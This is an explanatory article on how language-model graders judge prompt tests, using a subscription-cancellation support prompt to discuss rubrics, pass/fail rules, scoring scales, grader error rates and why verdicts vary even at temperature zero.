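# Using language models to grade prompt tests: how reliable the grades are and why people still check by hand

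## How a prompt test with a language-model grader works

A prompt is the text a developer gives a language model to tell it what to do, such as which role to play, which facts to use and what to leave out. Companies use prompts for customer support, document search and much else. Because a change of wording that improves one reply can make another worse, developers test a prompt before they release it. They collect sample inputs, run the prompt on each one and judge the replies. Programmers call this test an "eval", short for evaluation.

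Judging the replies is the slow part of a prompt test. A person can read 50 replies in an afternoon but can hardly do so after every edit to the prompt, so many teams have a second language model, the grader, judge the replies against written criteria. Researchers also call the grader an "LLM (large language model) judge" or an "autograder". It grades each reply within seconds. How far a team can rely on those grades, and how much it still has to read for itself, depends first on how the test is set up.

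Take a company that sells a subscription and has a language model answer customers who want to cancel. The scenario comes from Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge*, a guide to Promptfoo, which is an open-source program for running prompt tests. The company's instructions contain four facts: the customer opens Account Settings, clicks Subscription, clicks Cancel Subscription, and confirms. They also forbid any mention of refunds, billing periods or phone numbers. The team has 50 test cases and will release the prompt only if at least 45 of the replies pass. (The 50 cases, the bar of 45 and the grader's error rates further on are inventions, for illustration only.)

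### From a customer's message to a suite result

A case is one input and a description of a good reply. The simplest case in the example is a customer who asks how to cancel. A useful set also has awkward cases. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends a mix of typical, unusual and hostile inputs, including messages with typos, messages with two requests, and messages as short as "returns". The set also needs balance, because if every customer wants to cancel, a prompt that always produces the cancellation steps will score very well. A few of the 50 cases should come from customers who only want to change their credit card.

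*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Its reasoning is that early edits to a system tend to have large effects, which show up even in small samples. A mature product, where each edit changes little, may need more cases and harder ones.

The testing software sends each case to the prompt under test, meaning the company's instructions together with the model that runs them. This definition includes the model because the same instructions can produce quite different replies on a different model. One run on one case is called a trial, and the reply is called the output.

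Next the software assembles a second prompt, this one for the grader. It contains some general instructions, the output, and the rubric, which is the list of criteria the grader has to apply. A short rubric for the cancellation case could look like this:

- The reply points the customer to Account Settings.
- It names the cancel button and the confirmation step.
- It contains nothing about refunds, billing periods or phone numbers.
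- Return "pass" only if all of the above hold.

This output should pass: "Open Account Settings and choose Subscription. Click Cancel Subscription, confirm, and you're done." This one should fail: "Just ring our support line and we'll cancel for you. You have 30 days to get your money back." The second reads pleasantly, but the company has no support line and no 30-day refund policy.

Promptfoo's own version of the failing reply has the same two faults, and the guide's sample verdict fails it for the reason "Invented phone number and refund policy not in rubric." That reason is correct but incomplete, because the reply also gives none of the steps the customer needed. A developer who repaired the prompt using only the grader's reasons would fix just one of the two faults.

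The rubric in that example also leaves out the permitted facts, which appear only in the prompt under test. The grader therefore has no list to check a phone number against and must infer that the number is made up. That is easy here, but it would be much harder with an invented fifth step such as "enter your password again", which sounds like something a real website would require. A grader's instructions should at least include the facts it is supposed to check against.

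After the grader has judged all 50 outputs, the software calculates the share that passed, called the observed pass rate. The share that the team requires is the suite threshold, in this case 90%. The team releases the prompt if at least 45 outputs pass and otherwise sends it back for revision. The right threshold depends on the purpose of the test. Anthropic expects a pass rate close to 100% on a regression test, which checks that existing behaviour still works, and a low pass rate at first on a test of things the system still struggles with.

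### How Promptfoo turns the grader's answer into a pass or a fail

Tests can go wrong unnoticed when the grader's text is converted into a counted verdict. Promptfoo instructs the grader to return a structured record with three fields: a reason in words, a score between 0 and 1, and a "pass" field that is either true or false. The developer can also set a case threshold, the lowest score at which a single output can pass.

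Promptfoo's reference page, *LLM Rubric*, gives the exact rule. If the test case has no threshold, the pass field alone determines whether the output passes, and the score is only a number for charts. If the case has a threshold, pass must be true and the score must reach the threshold. If the grader leaves out the pass field, Promptfoo uses the score instead, and any score above zero passes unless the developer has set a threshold. If both fields are missing, the output fails. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule works out as follows.

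| The grader returns | No case threshold | Case threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| pass = true, score 1.0 | pass | pass |
| pass = true, score 0.5 | pass | fail |
| pass = true, score 0 | pass | fail |
| pass = false, score 0.9 | fail | fail |
| no pass field, score 0.1 | pass | fail |
| neither field | fail | fail |

The most worrying row is the one with a score of 0.1 and no pass field. Suppose the team rewrites its rubric to give partial credit, asks the grader only for a score, and forgets to set a threshold. A reply that names Account Settings but then invents refund terms might earn 0.1, and Promptfoo would count it among the 45. Promptfoo lists this as a common misconfiguration and suggests either setting a threshold or having the grader return the pass field explicitly.

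A garbled answer from the grader, or a call that breaks off, counts as a failed case even if the customer-support reply was perfect. That is the safer default for a release test, but a faulty connection can cause a low suite result, so someone has to check the failed rows before blaming the prompt.

OpenAI now also sends its own customers to Promptfoo. In March OpenAI (2026) agreed to buy the company that makes it, and in June it announced that it would close Evals, its own testing platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the closing date as 30 November 2026, but Gonzales (2026), reporting on 1 December in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, still described the closure as scheduled. OpenAI (2026) advises teams that move their tests to Promptfoo to check any rebuilt language-model grader before using it to decide whether a change has made things worse.

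### Why a language model does the grading

A team can instead use ordinary code to compare each output with a stored correct answer. When the prompt is supposed to return one of five category labels, for example, no method is better, because the label is either right or wrong. Exact comparison doesn't work for open-ended text, because a customer's question can be answered correctly in thousands of ways. Loosening the comparison doesn't help much. A search for the words "Cancel Subscription" would wrongly pass the reply "We have no Cancel Subscription button, so please write to us" and wrongly fail "Open your account settings, go to your subscription, press cancel and confirm".

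Another method, more capable than string matching but cheaper than a language-model grader, is to convert the reply and a reference answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are. Promptfoo recommends this when only closeness to one answer matters, and considers it usually more stable than a language-model grader. It works poorly for the cancellation example, because a reply with all four correct steps and an invented refund promise at the end would probably still be close to the reference answer, and the test has to catch that promise.

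Anthropic sorts graders into three types, which most teams combine.

| Type of grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-based | String matching, software tests, checks on the final state of a database | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug | Brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form; little nuance; limited on subjective tasks |
| Model-based | Scoring against a rubric, comparing two outputs, comparing with a reference, votes among several graders | Flexible, scalable, sensitive to nuance, able to handle open-ended and free-form text | Varies from run to run; costs more than code; needs calibration against human graders |
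| Human | Expert review, crowdsourced judgments, spot checks, live comparisons with users | The standard for quality; matches the judgment of expert users; serves to calibrate model-based graders | Expensive, slow, often dependent on scarce experts |

OpenAI adds disagreement among experts to the weaknesses Anthropic lists for human graders. This matters because human verdicts are the standard for judging the other two types of grader. Anthropic addresses the same problem in its definition of a good test case, which is one where two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. A case that fails this requirement adds noise whoever does the grading.

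In the running example, a sensible team would use all three methods. A line of code can search for anything that looks like a phone number. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. The language-model grader checks the replies against the rest of the rubric. If Promptfoo runs both checks on a case, the case fails if either check fails. People then read a sample of the replies and compare their verdicts with the grader's, which is the calibration in Anthropic's table.

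### One output, two outputs, or an output and a reference

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name and its first systematic study. The researchers wanted to rank chatbots by how much people liked their answers, which the multiple-choice benchmarks of the time measured poorly. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected about 30,000 votes from the public on a website where two anonymous chatbots answered the same question. As the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

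OpenAI's guide repeats that figure in nearly the same words for a later model, GPT-4.1. But the figure measures agreement about which of two chatbot answers is better on general questions, so it doesn't show how often a grader will apply a cancellation rubric correctly.

Zheng and colleagues also described the three grading methods that developers still use. In single-answer grading, the grader sees one output and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. The cancellation test has to use this method because the team wants to know whether each reply is good enough to send. However, the grader may miss small differences between two decent replies, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons do when the grading model changes.

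In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two outputs for the same case and picks the better one or declares a tie. OpenAI recommends either this or a pass/fail verdict as the more reliable choices. Pairwise comparison suits a team deciding between an old prompt and a new one, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough to release. In Promptfoo's version, the winning output passes and the others fail, so a reply with one invented policy can pass if the other has two. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of prompt versions. Five versions of the support prompt make ten pairs, so 50 cases require 500 comparisons, while grading each output separately would require 250 grades.

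Reference-guided grading gives the grader a known good answer to check the output against, which helps most when the grader might otherwise get the facts wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments with the ordinary instructions, but in only 3 with a reference solution in its prompt. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. Current models are far better at mathematics, so these error rates no longer apply. A model grading customer support replies can still make the same kind of mistake when the right answer is a company policy it has never seen.

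Writing full reference answers for 50 support cases is tedious, and a reference answer may be too narrow for open-ended replies. Promptfoo suggests writing a short grading note for each case instead, listing what the reply must contain, which alternatives are acceptable and what must not appear. For a customer who asks about a refund in the middle of cancelling, the note might be: "Must give the cancellation steps. May say that it has no information on refunds. Must not state a refund policy." This note also corrects the general rubric, which wrongly forbids any mention of refunds.

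### The two errors a grader can make

A grader can wrongly pass or fail an output. A grade is usually considered wrong if careful human reviewers would have reached a different verdict. The true pass rate is the share of outputs those reviewers would pass. The team wants to know this rate and uses the observed pass rate as an estimate of it.

Suppose a reply reads, "Go to your account settings, pick the subscription tab and choose to cancel; the site will ask you to confirm." A careful reviewer would pass it, but a grader that takes the rubric's "cancel button" literally might fail it because it doesn't mention a button. Errors like this lower the grader's sensitivity, which is the probability that it passes an output that deserves to pass.

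Suppose a reply gives all the steps correctly and closes with "You'll keep access until the end of your billing period." The reply should fail because the company's instructions don't include that fact and forbid discussing the subject. A grader might still pass it, since the sentence sounds helpful and many real subscriptions do work that way. That would be the opposite error. Specificity is the probability that the grader fails an output that deserves to fail.

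The grader in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, so on average it passes 95 of 100 good replies and fails 80 of 100 bad ones. Suppose that 40 of the 50 replies in one run deserve to pass. On average the grader passes 38 of those and 2 of the 10 bad ones, or 40 passes in total. The observed pass rate equals the true pass rate, 80%, even though four of the 50 verdicts are wrong. The errors cancel at this mix of good and bad replies, but not at most others.

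The two errors also have different consequences. A developer loses a few minutes reading a wrongly failed reply, but if the team releases the prompt because of wrongly passed replies, customers will get promises that the company never made.

### Chance enters twice

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. An unlikely token early in a reply can change the rest of it. OpenAI says traditional software testing is insufficient for language models because the same input sometimes produces a different output.

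Randomness enters a prompt test in two places. The model being tested samples its replies, so with the same prompt and customer message it may answer correctly on one run and add a refund promise on the next. The grader is also a language model and samples its verdict, so it may pass a borderline reply on one run and fail the same reply on another.

The usual remedy for the prompt under test is to run several trials per case. Anthropic describes two ways of combining the results, which give very different impressions of the same system. If a prompt succeeds in 75% of trials on a case, the chance of at least one success in three trials is about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The first figure suits a tool whose user can try again and keep the best result. Anthropic recommends the second, stricter count for customer-facing systems, because a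 customer who wants to cancel gets one reply and acts on it.

Running more trials does not separate the two sources of chance, because every new output also gets a new verdict. If the cancellation prompt scores 46 on one run and 44 on the next, the team can't tell from the totals alone whether the replies got worse or the grader judged differently. To find out, the team has to save the outputs and grade them again. If a verdict changes on the same saved reply under the same rubric, the change comes from the grader. Some tools make grading a separate step. Simon Willison's *46 posts tagged “evals”* describes a small program from July 2026 with one command to run the cases and another to grade the stored results, and Promptfoo lets a developer feed saved replies straight to the grader.

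## How the grader's instructions and scale shape its verdicts

A grader is a model plus its instructions, so the same model with a different rubric is in effect a different grader, with its own sensitivity and specificity.

Small changes to a grader's instructions can shift its scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge: The Importance of Harshness*, Michael Overton of the University of Idaho had GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, grade explanations that four models had given for labelling texts as positive, neutral or negative. The grader used nine criteria with five levels each, and nearly everything scored close to the top, although the prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations. Overton then added three lines telling the grader to be harsh but fair. The average coherence score of GPT-OSS's own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while the other three models' averages fell from between 4.8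 and 4.9 to between 4.3 and 4.5. Relevance scores stayed at 5.00 for almost all the models. Overton had no human grades for comparison, so we can't tell which scores were closer to the truth. A threshold of 4 for passing a test case would clearly mean something different under each prompt. Even rewording that keeps the meaning can change verdicts, as the next section shows.

### Rewriting a vague rubric

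Suppose the cancellation team starts with this rubric: "Pass the reply if it is helpful, accurate and polite." The rubric doesn't define "helpful", so the grader has to interpret it and may apply different standards to different replies.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found signs of such shifting standards. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The grader compares every pair of answers twice, the second time in reverse order, and should reach the same result both times. On the harder half of the suite, where one model wrote all six answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting results for 25% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat for 44%. When the grader first wrote a rubric for each question and applied it to every pair, the rate of conflicting results fell by 16.1%. This is a good reason to write the criteria down once,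 but the test measures only consistency, and a grader that consistently applied a wrong rubric would also do well.

For customers who ask how to cancel, a more specific rubric could read:

- The company has supplied only these facts: the customer opens Account Settings, clicks Subscription, clicks Cancel Subscription, and confirms.
- The reply must give these four steps in this order. Any clear wording will do.
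- The reply must state nothing else about the account, the service or company policy. An extra step, a refund rule, a billing date or a phone number means "fail". The reply may say that it has no information on refunds.
- Ignore tone and length.
- Return "pass" only if the reply meets both requirements.

The table shows the verdicts one would expect from a competent grader under each version.

| Reply | Vague rubric | Specific rubric |
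|---|---|---|
| "Open Account Settings and choose Subscription. Click Cancel Subscription, confirm, and you're done." | pass | pass |
| The same steps, then "You'll keep access until the end of your billing period." | probably pass | fail |
| The same steps, with "enter your password again" before the confirmation | probably pass | fail |
| "Go to your account settings, pick the subscription tab and choose to cancel; the site will ask you to confirm." | pass | pass |
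| "I have no information on refunds." Then the four steps | uncertain | pass |

The second and third replies, which would probably have passed before, now fail because the grader has a list to check them against. The fourth still passes because the rubric allows any clear wording.

*GIM* (2026), which describes a benchmark graded by five language models, gives four rules for rubric items. An item should make clear what meets it, test exactly one thing, be measurable, and not depend on another item's score. "Helpful, accurate and polite" breaks at least the first two rules. The new rubric is better, but its requirement that the output state "nothing else" still covers many possible faults in one line. The team will probably revise it after reading real outputs, because doing so often changes people's minds about what they want.

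### Pass/fail or a score

A pass/fail verdict suits the cancellation test because the team must decide yes or no on each reply. A numerical score gives more information, but it can let several small successes outweigh a serious fault. For example, if the grader awards 0.2 for each of the four steps and 0.2 for inventing nothing, a reply with all four steps and a false refund promise scores 0.8. That reply passes if the grader returns only a score and the case threshold is 0.8.

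Scores make more sense for qualities that come in degrees, such as how easy a reply is to follow. The author usually describes each level so that a 3 means the same thing for every reply. The grader has to process all of these descriptions again for every output, and *RubriX* (2026) points out that the added computation grows with both the number of levels and the length of each description. The descriptions also don't guarantee that the grader uses the whole scale. Overton's prompt described all five levels and still produced averages near 5. *Autorubric* (2026) also reports that graders tend to cluster at the ends of a graded scale. If only an exact match with the human score counts, this clustering makes them look less accurate than they are. Using fewer levels helps somewhat.

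The range of the scale also affects the grades. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so the short scale didn't force anyone into coarser judgments. The researchers measured absolute agreement, so a grader that always scores one point too low does badly even if it ranks the items perfectly. Models and people agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. The best scale varied by task, however, and on open-ended questions a model's scores on one scale often didn't match its scores on another, so a team can't simply convert a threshold of 4 out of 5 into 80 out of 100.

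### Why scores and comparisons disagree

A grader that scores one reply above another often fails to prefer that reply when it compares the two side by side. Feng and colleagues had each model score every answer twice, then checked the average scores against the same model's direct comparisons. For GPT-5-Chat, scores and comparisons agreed 78% of the time when the answers came from models of very different ability, but only 42% of the time when one model had written them all.

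Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, blame part of the disagreement on information lost in coarse scales. Before a grader writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose reply A gets a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, while reply B gets a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the difference disappears. The weighted averages preserve it:

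- Reply A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4
- Reply B: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6

With TrustJudge, the grader scores on a 100-point scale, and the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, is converted to a five-point scale. An older method, G-Eval, also weights scores by probability, but TrustJudge first rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The share of pairs whose scores conflicted with the direct comparison fell from 23.32% to 14.89% with Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, and from 27.95% to 22.60% with GPT-4o.

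Some of that improvement comes from how a conflict is defined. Wang and colleagues count a pair as conflicting when the two scores are equal but the comparison has a winner, and a finer scale produces fewer equal scores even if the grader's judgment is no better. The gain in accuracy was much smaller. TrustJudge's score for GPT-4o was closer to the human-checked score than the ordinary method's in 50.31% of cases on the five-point scale, almost exactly chance, and in 55.60% on the 100-point scale.

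This also explains why Wang and colleagues favour a 100-point scale in TrustJudge, while Li and colleagues found the best results at 0–5. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted a grader's verdicts to be consistent with each other, whereas Li and colleagues measured whether they agreed with people's. Finer scores may help a team rank five similar prompts, but agreement with people matters more when the team is deciding whether to release the cancellation prompt.

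Changing the answer format can also change a grader's verdict on the same text. In one example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

Feldhus and colleagues looked for the cause inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They traced which components affected a 1–5 rating and which affected a yes/no or similar label on the same texts. Both tasks used a shared group of components in the middle and later layers, then separate components that turned the judgment into a number or a word. The researchers argue that the shared components form a fairly stable judgment and that the final, format-specific ones distort it.

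To test this, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the activity of the shared components while a model processed a prompt for a top rating. They then inserted that activity into the same model while it processed a yes/no prompt that would normally produce a "No". If the shared part carries the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes". With Qwen2.5 7B, the answer changed in at least 99% of pairs on three tasks with a reasonable number of examples. With Gemma 3 27B, it changed in 96.8% of pairs on the sentence-similarity task but in only 0.7% on a task with three competing labels. The explanation is therefore convincing for some models and tasks but unsettled for others. The researchers acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the supposedly shared part depends on the format.

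Switching from a 1–5 score to pass/fail creates a new grader, even with the same model and criteria, so a team that tests prompts should check the grader against human labels again.

### One call for the whole rubric or one for each criterion

A common piece of advice is to split a rubric into separate criteria and give the grader one at a time. This should keep a good impression on one point from affecting the others, and it shows the developer exactly what failed. In April 2026 the research organisation RAND published a comparison that points the other way. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways of building a grader:

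- **Single rubric:** one call contains the task, the reply and the original human rubric.
- **Metaprompting:** a language model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and worked examples.
- **List of items:** the grader checks each required item in a separate call, gives it 0 or 1, and the software adds up the points.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a language model breaks a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
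- **DSPy optimisation:** a program called DSPy tries out variants of the instructions and keeps those with the lowest error on artificial examples.

The researchers applied these methods to 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests (from the HarmBench benchmark), 48 answers to specialist biology questions (BioTAQ), and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). Experts had already graded all of them. The graders were five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert grade, adjusted for the length of the scale. Lower numbers mean closer agreement with the experts. An error of 0.13 on the six-point essay scale is a little more than half a grade.

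| Task | Single rubric | List of items | Decomposition | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | – | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | – | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| BioTAQ | 0.120 | 0.144 | – | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| TwistDNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | – | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was clearly better on HarmBench and TwistDNA. On the essays and the biology answers, most of the differences for GPT-4.1 were too small to mean much. RAND's headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error, compares the single rubric with two weaker baseline graders, not with the more elaborate methods.

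With the single rubric, GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for about $0.19. An administrative assistant took about five hours and cost $300, and the assistants' grades were on average slightly further from the experts' than GPT-4.1's were. On the biology answers, GPT-4.1 and research assistants without specialist training did about equally well. Only three people graded each set, and the cost comparison leaves out the expert grades needed to measure GPT-4.1's accuracy.

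The RAND result doesn't show that itemised rubrics are a mistake. The biology rubric was a list of up to 22 one-point items, and the single-rubric method handled the whole list in one call, so a rubric can have separate criteria without a separate call for each. In the decomposition test, a model also wrote the criteria, and an algorithm fitted the weights to artificial examples. A person reviewed them but changed nothing. A checklist written by someone who knows the cancellation policy might do better.

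Separate calls did help in one case, the biology answers, where they reduced the error of all three smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved the most, from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to keep track of many criteria at once. But on the DNA logs, separate calls increased the error of all five models, so model size can't be the whole explanation. Dev and colleagues recommend using the single rubric by default and testing separate calls for smaller models or long lists of criteria.

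All five of RAND's models are now old, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) mainly studied whether cheap classifiers could replace language-model graders, but they also had three recent models grade both whole rubrics and single criteria, over about 5,000 judgments with human labels. Their main conclusions were the same either way. Grading each criterion in a separate call multiplied the number of requests but increased the cost far less.

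Splitting a grade into criteria that must all be met also tends to make the grader stricter, even if no single judgment improves. Suppose there are five criteria, and the grader wrongly fails a good reply on each one 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, only 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of good replies pass. Under the same assumption, a grader that catches any single fault 80% of the time catches at least one of two faults 96% of the time.

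The cancellation rubric has only two requirements, so one call to a strong model is the sensible starting point. Separate calls make more sense if the list grows to 20 rules, or if the team uses a small model to save money or needs a reliable count of how often each rule fails.

### Asking for reasons before the verdict

A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so a written explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Otherwise it can only justify a verdict the grader has already given.

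Feng and colleagues compared their usual prompt, which asked for a detailed explanation and then a verdict, with one that asked for the verdict alone. Without the explanation, most graders became less consistent on both the easy and the hard answers. On the hard answers, Qwen3 30B became 52% less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Raising the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS from low to high brought only a small gain.

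*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Reasoning helped when the grader had to verify something step by step, as in mathematics and code. It made little difference when the right choice was obvious, and it made grading worse when the grader began considering things irrelevant to the task. A model trained to reason isn't automatically a better grader either. Wang and colleagues found that when a version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its scores conflicted with its comparisons in 58.75% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary version.

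Checking a support reply against four permitted facts is a verification task, so reasoning should help. But reasoning could also lead the grader to accept the sentence about the billing period because customers would find it useful. A narrow instruction reduces that risk: "List every claim the reply makes about the service, check each one against the permitted facts, then give the verdict."

### Reference answers and an "unknown" option

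A reference answer prevented most of the wrong acceptances in the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, but it doesn't make up for a weak model. The Prometheus grader in RAND's study received a reference answer with each case, yet its error on HarmBench was 0.346, against 0.098 for GPT-4.1 without one. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the older model Prometheus was built on. For the cancellation test, the list of permitted facts gives the grader most of what a reference answer would, without suggesting that only one wording is correct. Cases with an unusual request still need their own grading notes.

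A customer may ask about a discount that appears in neither the rubric nor the notes, and a grader that can only answer "pass" or "fail" will have to guess. Rao and Callison-Burch gave their graders a "cannot assess" option and left those answers out when they calculated accuracy. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of graders, but it can mislead in a release test. Suppose the grader passes 44 of the 50 replies, fails three and marks three as unknown. The observed pass rate over all 50 is 88%, below the 90% threshold. Without the three unknowns, it is 44 out of 47, or almost 94%, and the prompt appears to pass. The team should count an unknown as "not passed" until someone has read the reply, and then add the missing fact to the grading notes.

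## Why the same output can get different grades

Suppose the cancellation team saves one reply and sends it to the same grading model ten times with the same rubric. The reply gives the four permitted steps and ends with "You'll keep access until the end of your billing period." It should fail, but the grader passes it three times. The grades differ because, while the grader writes its answer, the software picks words at random and the computer rounds numbers.

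### Temperature

The software calculates the probability of each possible next token from a raw score that the model gives it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the token with the highest score. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

p = exp(z / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

Suppose the grader is about to write its verdict, and only "fail" and "pass" are plausible. If "fail" has a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1, the formula gives these values at other settings:

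| Temperature | "fail" | "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| close to 0 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The formula doesn't work at exactly zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to always take the most likely token.

A grader that writes an explanation first makes hundreds of these choices before it reaches the verdict. On one run it may write that the sentence about the billing period "adds a claim outside the permitted facts", and on another that the sentence "is a harmless clarification". Either explanation may make the verdict that follows almost certain, so the two runs can end in opposite grades.

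Some teams fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that the software makes the same random choices every time. This makes a verdict repeatable, but it is still only one of the verdicts the grader could have given. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call this "fixed randomness" in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* They had three language models choose the best of five answers to each question in 100 rounds, changing only the seed. Agreement among the three models within a round ranged from 0.167 to 1.00, although half the rounds fell between 0.395 and 0.469. A researcher who had fixed the seed and run a single round could have reported any of these figures.

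### Why temperature zero still gives different verdicts

Even at a temperature of zero, where the model makes no random choices, the same input often produces different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the open model Qwen3 235B answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

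The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers for 1000 + 4 + 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then it rounds 1008 to 1010.

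A language model adds up many numbers for every token, and the chips that run it split these sums into parts. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split the sums. The cancellation team's grader can therefore get slightly different numbers at a busy time of day than at a quiet one. When Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers came out identical, which is strong evidence for the explanation, at least in this set-up. The fix also made the system slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

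Hardware can also change a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's answers differed between set-ups on more than 90% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark when it used a common 16-bit number format, but on only 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits. However, 32-bit arithmetic takes twice the memory and time, so many commercial services can't easily use it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists driver versions and software library updates as other possible causes of such differences.

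Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition changes because of the timing of operations that run in parallel. Thinking Machines disputes this, because a chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware in their experiments, so their results fit either explanation. A team that uses a grader over the internet doesn't control the batch size or the hardware.

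Most rounding differences are far too small to matter. They change the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model on one set-up preferred "know" to "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. On another it preferred "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. With the billing-period reply, the same thing could happen as follows (the percentages are invented):

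1. The grader has written "The last sentence is". The next token could be "an", as in "an extra claim", at 48.3%, or "a", as in "a helpful clarification", at 48.2%.
2. On the next run the server is busier and uses a larger batch. The sums come out slightly differently, and "a" now leads by 48.3% to 48.2%.
3. At temperature zero the software always takes the leading token, so it writes "a" instead of "an".
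4. The grader continues with "a helpful clarification and states no policy", after which "pass" is the most likely verdict.

When two grades are almost equally likely, a shift of 0.1 percentage points in their probabilities can reverse the choice at temperature zero, though it would hardly affect the odds at a temperature of 1. Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes most of the variation on clear cases but can leave a good deal on close ones.

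### How often verdicts flip

The flip rate is the share of repeated grades that differ from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (number of grades with the most common verdict ÷ total number of grades)

The billing-period reply got seven fails in ten grades, so its flip rate is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. With only two possible verdicts, the flip rate can't exceed 50%. The rate measures how consistent the grades are, not whether they are correct.

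*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026) used this formula to test two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at a temperature of 1. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but rates varied widely between tasks. The median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each model gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight tasks, and had a flip rate above 20% on another eight. The highest rate was 56%, which was possible only because the graders could also declare a tie.

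At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A small part of this drop arose because Yagubyan ran only ten trials per task at this setting, and fewer trials slightly lower the measured rate. A grader equally likely to give either of two verdicts would show an average flip rate of about 44% over 50 trials but only 38% over ten, because small samples are more often lopsided by chance.

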